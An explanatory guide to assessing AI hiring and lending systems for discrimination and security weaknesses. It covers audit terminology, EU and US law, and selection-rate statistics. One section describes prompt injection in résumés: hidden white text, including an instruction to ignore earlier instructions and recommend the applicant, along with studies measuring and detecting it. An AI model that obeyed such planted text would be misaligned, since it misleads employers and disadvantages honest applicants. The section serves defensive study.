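# Assessing AI outputs for discrimination and security weaknesses, and auditing the results independently

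## What is assessed, and who does the assessing

Employers, lenders and public agencies use artificial intelligence to help decide whom to interview, what a loan costs or whether a benefit claim succeeds. Assessing such a system for discrimination means checking whether its outputs disadvantage people because of race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected characteristic. Assessing it for security means checking whether an unauthorized person can change its outputs, or make it disclose or do something its operator never intended. An audit is more formal, in that the examiner compares the system with criteria fixed in advance and reports a conclusion. Developers, buyers, regulators, hired firms, researchers and journalists all do some of this work, and they often use the same terms to mean different things.

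### One application, from submission to rejection

For example, an employer might buy résumé-screening software built around a large language model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and writes replies to written instructions. An applicant uploads a résumé as a PDF. A parser extracts the text and passes it to the model with the job description and the vendor's instruction to score each candidate from 0 to 100. Applicants who score 70 or more go onto a ranked list, from which a recruiter picks ten to interview. This applicant scores 66 and receives a rejection email the same evening, without any human having opened the file.

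Unequal outcomes can arise at almost any step. The model may score the same career lower under a different name, or deduct points for a break in employment, which more women than men have. The recruiter may favour some names on the ranked list over others. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that evaluators do this regardless of the candidate's quality, so an applicant who wrote the résumé unaided, or with a different assistant, can lose out. An assessor would have to check who uses which assistant to know whether this hurts any protected group.

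The file is the easiest place to manipulate the output, because the applicant controls it completely. Recruiters are unlikely to notice white text on a white page or text in one-point type, but the parser extracts it with everything else. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched for such text in 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company. Their detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%. A small share of these contained commands, such as to ignore earlier instructions and recommend the applicant. More than nine in ten contained only hidden professional content, such as lists of skills or requirements copied from the job advertisement. The practice is older than language models, as applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019 to influence ordinary keyword searches.

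Strictly speaking, only the commands are prompt injection, meaning text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction even though the text's author has no authority to give one. Zhang and colleagues also use the term for the hidden keywords. The difference matters because an employer that looks only for commands will miss most of what applicants do.

Nobody knows how often the hidden text worked. Zhang and colleagues had no data on who got interviews, and they deliberately did not try the attacks on live systems. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from controlled experiments in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They added self-promotional text that contained no new qualifications, and it reliably raised applicants in the model's ranking when candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it. When candidates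 varied in quality, the average effect was weaker, though a worse candidate sometimes overtook a better one. Applicants near a cut-off are probably similar in quality, so this favourable condition may be fairly common where a change in rank can affect who is selected.

### The basic terms

The screening software is an automated decision system, which is software whose output makes or materially influences a decision about a person. The output is whatever the software produces for that purpose, in this case the score, the rank and any written recommendation.

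"Materially" is the difficult word. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, whose main duties begin in January 2027, the output must be a more than trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reader. A model that scores a résumé therefore falls inside the definition, while one that only condenses it generally falls outside. But a summary that omits a candidate's best qualification can lead to rejection just as a low score can, so an assessor looking for harm, and not only for legal exposure, has reason to test summaries too.

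The developer builds the system, and the deployer uses it to make decisions about people. In the example, the vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds its own screening tool is both, although the Colorado General Assembly exempted companies from the developer's duties if they develop a tool only for internal use.

A protected group consists of people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of that characteristic, as when the model gives a résumé a lower score if the name on it is a woman's and everything else is the same. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. An example would be deducting points for career breaks when the job does not require an unbroken career.

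A model can still discriminate after names and sex are deleted from the résumés, because other details, such as a women's college, a sports team or the career break, act as proxies. It can also discriminate when groups pass at equal rates. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two biases cancel and the group's overall pass rate looks normal. Individual applicants still face different rules. Ferrara counts reliance on proxies as unequal treatment, which is broader than the definition above.

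A security weakness is a flaw that lets someone without authority change an output, obtain information or trigger an action. The parser in the example has one because it accepts text that no human can see. When AI writes software, a flaw in the generated code also counts, because whoever runs the code is exposed to it.

### Why the model alone is the wrong thing to test

Suppose two employers use the same model to score the same 100 men and 100 women. The first sets a cut-off of 60, which 50 men and 45 women pass. The second sets a cut-off of 80, which 20 men and 10 women pass. The impact ratio, which here is the women's pass rate divided by the men's, is 0.9 for the first employer and 0.5 for the second. A vendor's test on default settings is therefore of little use to an employer with different settings.

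Hidden text is a similar case on the security side. A tester who types plain text into the model won't find the problem, because it arises when the text a parser extracts differs from the page a human sees.

The test should include the recruiter too. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a race-biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, people chose across groups at equal rates. A recruiter who follows a biased AI this closely offers little protection against its bias. But *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a comparison on a real recruitment platform, found that recruiters who searched the CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than those from AI matching, and that more deliberation went with fairer results. The findings are compatible because people in the experiment started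 from the AI's suggestion, while recruiters on the platform searched for themselves. What reviewers see first and how much time they take both seem to matter, so an assessor has to observe both. The Colorado General Assembly's definition of meaningful human review has similar requirements. The reviewer needs training and the authority to overrule the system, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output.

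Testing should therefore cover the configured system: the model with its instructions, the parser and filters around it, the cut-off score, and the human who acts on the result. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, calls this wider arrangement the "decision architecture" and says the regulators are concerned with the overall process.

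Most existing methods assess less than the full system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% the full system. The paper's own screening of 4,259 documents found 58 on AI audits that examined how a system's parts work together. About two thirds of those proposed or outlined an approach instead of applying an existing one. The searches ended in November 2024, so the situation may have improved. On recruitment, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) warns that a score for the final output can conceal earlier failures. For example, a good average score on the shortlist doesn't show whether the parser garbled some applications before the model scored them.

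### What each kind of examination produces

People often call six different activities "assessment" or "audit". They are easiest to tell apart by what the client receives at the end.

| Activity | What it produces | In the résumé example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A measurement, obtained by a set procedure | Pass rates for men and women at the cut-off in use |
| Risk assessment | A rating of possible harms by likelihood and severity | A high rating for hidden text that alters the shortlist |
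| Impact assessment | An account of whom the system affects and how, usually before launch | A description of which applicants may lose out and what recourse they have |
| Red-teaming | Working examples of failure, from deliberate attempts to cause it | A PDF that lifts an unqualified candidate over the cut-off |
| Audit | A conclusion on how far the system meets stated criteria | A finding that the employer does or does not meet a written fairness requirement |
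| Certification | A formal statement by an independent body that the system meets the requirements | A certificate that the vendor shows to buyers |

A successful red team shows that a failure is possible, but measuring how often it occurs in ordinary use takes testing. An audit can draw on both, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats evaluations and red-teaming as the components of a model audit.

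Comparing this material with a requirement makes the work an audit. According to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for this field, the auditor must know the requirements before starting in order to tell which information is relevant. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) separates audits from risk and impact assessments on similar grounds. Those assessments are typically internal, whereas an effective external audit has to reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum concluded that an audit without commonly agreed standards can give advice but not assurance, and few such standards existed for AI in 2022.

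Certification also involves a public statement. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, only a third party can certify. When a vendor issues the same statement about its own product, it is called a "declaration". Neither a certificate nor a declaration is in itself a legal guarantee.

Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum uses "audit" for nearly any assessment of an algorithm, from a check of governance papers to an inspection of the code. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology, and "assurance" when the examination also covers the organisation's processes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the developers of the most capable models, describes levels of assurance. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and verifies more directly. Someone who receives a document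 titled "AI audit" should look first for the criteria and then for the conclusion. If it has no criteria, it is probably a test report or a consultant's advice, which may still be useful.

### First, second and third parties

Two conventions classify the same examiner differently. ISO/IEC classifies examiners by their interest in the system and by who controls them. A first-party examination comes from the system's provider or from an outside consultant whom the provider controls. A second-party examination comes from someone with a user's interest, such as an employer that tests the software before buying it. A third-party examination comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

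Much of the AI literature instead classifies audits by the auditor's contractual relationship with the audited organisation. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, defines first-party audits as those done by internal teams, second-party audits as those done by contractors, and third-party audits as those done by people with no contract with the organisation. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses nearly the same scheme. An audit firm that the vendor pays but does not control is therefore a third party under the first convention and a second party under this one.

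This has already caused a public dispute. Researchers under contract to pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts that pymetrics marketed the result as a third-party audit, and that many members of the research community objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Under the ISO/IEC definition, payment alone would not rule out the label, but employee co-authorship is harder to reconcile with any notion of independence. The safest sense of "third-party audit" is an examination against stated criteria by a body independent of both developer and deployer. A reader who sees the label can ask who paid for the work, who controlled it, and who wrote the report.

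Internal examiners can see everything, and they can sometimes stop a project. In 2018, for example, the press reported that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. But outsiders seldom learn of such reviews, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives this as one reason why the public does not regard internal audits as credible.

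### With or without the organisation's cooperation

An invited auditor of the résumé system can obtain the model's instructions, the scores and the rejected applications, but usually works within a scope that the client agreed to. An uninvited researcher can send fictitious applications through the employer's public form and count the invitations, but cannot see the scores or the cut-off. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) lists regulators, academics, journalists, civil society groups and specialised law firms among the outsiders who scrutinise systems. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that such examiners may have only public data.

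*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* does not treat examinations without adequate access as audits in the conventional sense. That is reasonable if the aim is assurance, since an outsider who finds nothing may have been unable to look. But limited access is a poor reason to ignore what outsiders do find. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica showed that a tool for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, even though ProPublica had no contract with the tool's maker.

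Regulators can gain access without a company's invitation. According to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, the UK's competition authority can use its statutory powers to request data and code. The Forum also describes how Australia's regulator inspected the ranking algorithms of the hotel site Trivago and found that they gave weight to the commissions hotels paid.

### Why discrimination and security concern the same decision

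Interview places are limited, so a hidden instruction that gets one applicant onto the list pushes another off. The employer's selection then differs from the one its criteria would have produced, and any comparison of groups based on that selection includes the effect of the manipulation.

The defence can also distort the selection by flagging honest résumés. HireEZ has built Zhang and colleagues' detectors into its production systems. In a comparison set of 62,029 résumés, the cheaper detector flagged 793. From manual checks, the researchers estimate that about 683 of these contained deliberate manipulation. The other 110 or so were mostly honest résumés with decorative text in the background colour, fragments of a watermark from conversion software, or unusual headers and footers.

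Flag rates also differed by region. In the more recent of the two datasets, they were 1.29% for Asia, 1.23% for Europe and 1.01% for North America. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that differences in job markets and application habits may be the reason. But roughly one flag in seven was wrong, and if the wrong flags cluster in templates or software common in one region, they could explain part of the gap. The researchers did not break the errors down by group. Most laws do not treat region as a protected characteristic, but it can correlate with national origin and ethnicity closely enough that an employer using such a filter should check for discrimination. An employer that automatically rejects every flagged résumé and computes its hiring statistics only on the rest would count wrongly flagged résumés as blocked attacks and leave them out of its discrimination figures.

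## Listing the systems and finding which legal duties apply

An organisation can only assess the systems it knows about, so it first needs an inventory. It is safer to start by listing the decisions the organisation makes about people and asking, for each one, what the decision-maker looked at and which software produced it. Asking the IT department for a list of "AI tools" is likely to miss some. For example, a recruiter may have switched on a ranking feature in software the company bought years ago to store applications, or a claims officer may be pasting cases into a chatbot.

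For the résumé screener described above, the entry would record the score, the cut-off of 70, the automatic rejection email and the recruiter who picks ten people from the list. It would also record where applicants live, the vendor, the version in use and what the vendor sells the product for. An applicant's home state determines whether the employer needs to check Illinois law, Colorado law or Connecticut's SB 5. From January 2027, a rejected applicant in Colorado can ask for the system's name, version and developer. Under the Colorado General Assembly's act, a developer is not liable for discrimination that results from a use it never intended, marketed or contracted for. An employer that ranks candidates with a tool sold only for drafting emails would probably face such a claim alone.

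### How a system drops off the list

Organizations usually justify leaving a system off the list by saying that "a human makes the decision", and some legal definitions encourage this. Since 2022, Illinois has required employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants if they rely "solely" on AI analysis of video interviews to choose whom to meet in person. An employer whose recruiter also briefly reviews the recordings can argue that the requirement doesn't apply.

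California's privacy rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Under this test, the screener's rejection of the applicant who scored 66 was automated, because nobody opened the file. The recruiter considered and passed over someone who scored 80, so that rejection may not have been automated, even though the score determined how far up the recruiter's list the person appeared.

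Other exclusions depend on the system's purpose. The Colorado General Assembly left fraud prevention and cybersecurity technologies out of its definition of a consequential decision. A fraud score that delays someone's benefit payment could therefore fall outside the act. A filter that rejects résumés containing hidden text arguably could too, even when it rejects an honest applicant.

In the EU, a developer can conclude that a system in a listed high-risk area is not itself high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, such as candidate-ranking tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, kept the duty to document such a conclusion and register the system, but with less paperwork.

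General discrimination law applies to a decision whether a language model, a spreadsheet or a person made it. The inventory should therefore include everything that materially influences a decision, and record separately which laws apply and who made that judgement. Otherwise the organisation can lose track of a system just because one statute doesn't cover it.

### Four different duties

Complying with a law can mean testing a system, keeping records about it, paying an independent examiner, or only telling people that the system exists. The table shows which of these duties each of the main laws imposes.

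| Law | Test or assess | Document | Independent audit | Notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (mostly from December 2027) | Yes, including data bias, accuracy and cybersecurity | Yes | Only for some biometric systems and products | Yes |
| California employment rules (since October 2025) | No direct duty, but testing counts as evidence | Yes, for four years | No | No |
| California privacy rules (phased in from 2026) | Risk assessment | Yes | Cybersecurity only, and an internal auditor may do it | Yes |
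| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI amendment (since January 2026) | No | No AI-specific duty in the statute | No | Yes |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | No | Yes, for three years | No | Yes |

Unlike these laws, New York City's Local Law 144 requires an ordinary private employer to hire an outsider to check its screening software for bias, which is why it gets so much attention for a municipal law.

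### The European Union

The AI Act calls the developer the "provider". The Act's high-risk list includes systems that filter job applications, score people's creditworthiness or evaluate eligibility for public benefits. The provider of such a system must examine its training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to prevent and reduce them. It must also make the system appropriately accurate, state the level of accuracy in the instructions, and protect the system against attempts to alter its outputs. The Act specifically mentions manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model err, and hidden text in a résumé fits the second description.

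Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, how humans will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that screens résumés for its own vacancies is normally exempt, even though its system is high-risk.

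Most providers of systems on the high-risk list assess their own conformity. In ISO/IEC's terms, the result is a declaration rather than a certificate. Biometric systems are the main exception. Their providers can choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied recognised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, they must go to a "notified body", an outside assessor designated by a member state. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the product's own safety legislation determines the procedure. The European Union's amendment clarifies that the whole product does not automatically have to go to a notified body because it contains a high-risk component.

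A bias test also needs data on which groups people belong to. European data protection law gives special protection to much of this data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not sex or age, and restricts its use. The original AI Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using specially protected data to detect and correct bias. The European Union has now extended that legal basis to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. The amendment's recitals give the example of tools that score applications for permits or licences, where bias can exclude a group from a public service.

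The permission covers only exceptional and strictly necessary use, and the original safeguards still apply. An organisation must first consider whether other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would work instead. It must then control access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An employer therefore can't use this provision to build a permanent database of applicants' ethnicity.

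The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, reports that the date for AI embedded in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. The European Union said the delay was needed because technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready. Existing equality law still prohibits unjustified indirect discrimination in employment, so an employer can lose a case over an AI system before the high-risk duties apply to it.

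### California and Illinois

California has two sets of rules with different aims. The state Civil Rights Council's employment regulations apply to any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a human make one, and they prohibit using it in a way that discriminates. They do not require bias testing, but in a lawsuit the quality, recency and scope of any testing are relevant, as are the results and the employer's response to them. An employer that finds a disparity and does nothing about it may therefore have created evidence that can be used against it.

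The privacy rules, which took effect on 1 January 2026, apply to larger businesses and those that trade in personal data. A business that uses automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, must assess the risks to people's privacy. It must do this before the processing starts, or by 31 December 2027 if the processing was already under way. From January 2027, businesses must also tell people about such technology before using it on them and, with exceptions, let them opt out.

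Some of these businesses also need an annual cybersecurity audit. The first reports are due in April 2028 for those with revenue above $100 million, and in 2029 or 2030 for smaller ones. The auditor must be independent but can be an employee, provided they don't audit their own work. The audit examines measures that protect personal information, such as encryption and access controls. It doesn't replace testing the outputs, because a company could pass the audit even if its résumé screener followed instructions hidden in white text.

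Illinois regulates the result more directly. Its amendment forbids employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment, promotion, discipline or dismissal, and from using postal codes as a proxy for protected groups. Employers must also give notice that they use AI for these purposes. The act does not prescribe a test, but an employer probably could not know whether it complies without one.

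### Colorado replaces assessments with notices

In 2024, Colorado passed what many called the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments and report any discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general.

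None of this took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed the act with stated reservations, and efforts to rewrite it failed in 2025, though legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, reports that xAI relied on freedom of speech and equal protection, and that the US Justice Department moved to intervene. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

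The new act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay the act, but EPIC thought the repeal might make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

A deployer must first give notice that it uses a covered system; a prominent public notice is enough. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the system's role in it, and to explain the person's rights. The person can have inaccurate data corrected and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must tell deployers about intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and material updates. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, violators usually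 get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed.

Colorado's new AI act drops the old act's duty of care, risk programmes and impact assessments, a loss that EPIC emphasises. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, argues that companies may adopt the same measures anyway. The new act divides fault for discrimination between developer and deployer, and voids contracts that shift liability for one party's own acts to the other. Each therefore has a reason to collect evidence that it took care. Goodwin also thinks the new threshold for how much an output must matter is probably lower than the old "substantial factor" test.

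Goodwin's incentive depends on someone bringing a credible discrimination claim. A notice covers only the decision about one rejected applicant, while a pattern across a thousand applicants is visible only in the employer's records. The act does not require anyone to search those records for one. Its examples of records to keep include version numbers, changelogs and documentation of mitigation changes, but not scores or group membership, so an employer could keep everything listed and still be unable to calculate a selection rate.

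### The dispute over disparate impact

Federal law applies alongside all these state laws, and its central question is whether unequal results can be unlawful without discriminatory intent. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employer required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job. The Supreme Court ruled both requirements unlawful, even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent.

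Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into the statute in 1991. A claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

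President Trump's executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to deprioritise enforcement of disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, made the fullest legal argument for the change on 9 June 2026 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*.

The Office mainly argues that an employer that fears liability for unequal results has a reason to manage its results by race, because nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another. Its example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did better. In 2009, the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was unlawful because the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. The Office concludes that the disparate-impact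 doctrine is constitutional only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

It would therefore make claims much harder to win. Employers would need to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and the Office presumes that common selection procedures, such as aptitude tests and background checks, are job-related. Claimants would have to prove that the specific practice, not an outside factor, caused the disparity. They would also have to show that their alternative works equally well, taking cost into account.

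The concern about quotas is legitimate, but the Office's reading of the statute looks strained. It treats "necessity" as little more than "helpful". The Office also has to explain why Duke Power lost despite the finding on intent. It argues that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the new test on the day Title VII took effect. That may well be true of Duke Power, but the Court's stated reason was that Congress had directed the act at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

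A requirement of likely intent also works poorly for software. A model can learn from past hiring decisions to penalise career breaks without anyone at the vendor or the employer wanting that result or even knowing about it. If liability depends on likely intent, an employer that never checks for such results faces little legal risk.

The opinion also makes correcting a model riskier. Under its reasoning, even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that replaces a model after a bad test result could be accused of this, yet refusing a better alternative exposes it to liability under the third step of the statutory test. It is probably safer to choose a replacement that applies the same rule to everyone, and to document that it predicts job performance at least as well as the old model.

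### What the federal retreat leaves in place

Other agencies have also moved away from disparate impact. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department rescinded its rule in July 2026. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission abandoned the approach in August, arguing that such cases exceed its authority and effectively make companies make decisions based on race.

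According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has removed its guidance on measuring the adverse impact of hiring algorithms from its website. The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 rules that contain the four-fifths rule. By October, the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reports that final action is projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, so anyone who relies on the Guidelines should check their status first.

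None of this repeals Title VII or overrules *Griggs*. As the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory points out, private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under the opinion unless the courts decide otherwise. The opinion does not address age discrimination, which falls under a different statute. Age discrimination is one of the grounds of *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over applicant-screening software. State laws, including the Illinois ban on discriminatory effects, are also unaffected.

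Title VII normally requires claimants to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity, which is difficult if a vendor's model combines hundreds of features into one score. But if claimants can show that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. An employer that cannot explain what its screening tool does could therefore make it easier for claimants to meet this requirement.

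Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Stopping would be unwise for most of them because private claimants can still sue, a later administration could reverse the policy, and the Office of Legal Counsel itself accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination. An employer without its own figures would first learn of a disparity from a claimant's figures.

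## Measuring unequal outcomes in decision records

An employer that already uses a screening system can check its own records to see whether groups fare differently. It needs one row per application, with the job, the date, the system's version and cut-off, the outcome and the applicant's group. The arithmetic is mostly division, but deciding which rows to count together is harder, and a careless choice can hide a large disparity.

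### Choosing the decision, the groups and the period

Even a simple hiring process contains several decisions. In the résumé example, the software applies the cut-off and the recruiter picks from the ranked list. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Uniform Guidelines tell employers to check first whether the whole process for each job has an adverse impact, and to examine the individual steps if it does. Otherwise, employers usually don't need to look further.

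An assessor of hiring software should compare groups' selection rates at each step as well as across the whole process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse a test that disproportionately excludes one group. Steps that look acceptable separately can also produce a larger disparity together. If women pass the software's cut-off at 0.85 times the men's rate, and the recruiter then picks women from the resulting list at 0.9 times the men's rate, women's overall selection rate is only about 0.77 times men's.

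The count of applicants should include everyone who applied and did not withdraw, even those whose résumés a filter rejected for hidden text. It should exclude duplicates and test records.

The EEOC compares the selection rates of men and women, and compares each racial or ethnic group's rate with the highest rate among those groups. It asks for annual figures on groups that make up at least about 2% of the local labour force or of the applicants. The Guidelines do not cover age or disability, but other laws prohibit discrimination on both grounds, so an assessor should include them where the data exist.

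A year of decisions gives more reliable figures than a month. But if the vendor replaced the model in June, or the cut-off changed, a figure for the whole year describes neither the old system nor the new one. It is best to settle the period and groupings before anyone sees the results, because someone who can try enough of them will eventually find one that passes.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

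A group's selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. Dividing that rate by the highest rate among the groups gives the impact ratio. In one of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 60% of white, 51% of Black, 48% of Hispanic and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios for the last three groups are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the ratio for American Indians is below four-fifths.

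The Uniform Guidelines (EEOC, 1978) generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule was always a rule of thumb, and it is losing official support. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines, and OPM, which manages the federal civil service, has removed references to them from its personnel regulations. Auditors can still calculate the ratio if the Guidelines are rescinded.

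The ratio of selection rates is a poor measure of disparity when nearly everyone passes. The EEOC gives the example of a hypothetical rule against arrest records that disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white ones. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so their ratio is 0.94, which is close to parity, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. Fraud filters have the same problem because they clear most people. For such systems, an assessor should also compare how often each group receives the unfavourable outcome.

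Some outcomes are numbers rather than a yes or no. For the interest rate on a loan, the assessor can compare the average rate for each group, or the share of each group that received a rate above a fixed level.

### Whether chance could explain the gap

Suppose an employer selects 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The impact ratio is 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold, but the EEOC considers the numbers too small to show anything because one different choice would change the result. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) reports simulations in which the rule often indicated adverse impact even though the underlying groups did not differ.

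The usual check is the two-proportion z-test. It compares the gap between two selection rates with the gaps that chance alone would tend to produce:

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two groups' selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their numbers of applicants, and $p$ is the selection rate for both groups combined. If both groups had the same chance of selection, $z$ would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. Analysts therefore call a gap statistically significant when $z$ is outside that range.

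For example, an employer hiring for a warehouse job might select 160 of 200 applicants from group X and 120 of 200 from group Y. The selection rates are 80% and 60%, or 70% overall. Dividing the gap of 0.20 by its standard error of 0.046 gives a z of about 4.4, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With a tenth as many applicants and the same rates, z would be only 1.4.

OFCCP, the US Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, said in 2019 that it uses the z-test for pools of 30 or more people and Fisher's exact test for smaller ones. Fisher's test counts the possible ways of distributing the selections between the groups, so it doesn't rely on the z-test's approximation, which fails with small numbers. OFCCP also said it generally would not pursue a ratio below 0.8 unless the disparity was statistically and practically significant.

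A statistically significant difference can still be trivial. If a system selects 50% of 50,000 men and 49% of 50,000 women, z is about 3.2 and the impact ratio is 0.98. An assessor needs both the ratio, which measures the size of the difference, and the test, which assesses whether chance could plausibly explain it.

### Why each job needs its own calculation

Suppose the same employer also hires for a finance job and selects 60 of 200 applicants from group X and 100 of 200 from group Y.

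| Job | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 160 of 200 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.75 against Y | 4.4 |
| Finance | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.60 against X | 4.1 |
| Both together | 220 of 400 (55%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 1.00 | 0 |

The combined figures show no disparity, although each job has a large and statistically significant one. The finance department's preference for group Y does not help a group Y applicant who was rejected for a warehouse job.

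Pooling records across jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose an employer selects 80% of applicants from both groups for one job and 20% for another. If 150 people from X apply for the first job and 50 for the second, while 50 people from Y apply for the first and 150 for the second, the pooled selection rates are 65% for X and 35% for Y. The pooled impact ratio is 0.54, although the ratio within each job is 1.

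However, testing jobs separately produces false alarms. Among 100 jobs with no real disparity, about five will have a significant z by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the jobs it flags. It uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups had equal chances.

The assessor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit. With five jobs and a 5% false-alarm rate, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Suppose the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.041 and 0.30. The largest p-value within its limit is 0.025, so the assessor flags that job and the two with smaller values. The job with a p-value of 0.041 would have counted as significant if the employer had tested it alone.

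### Four million applications through one vendor

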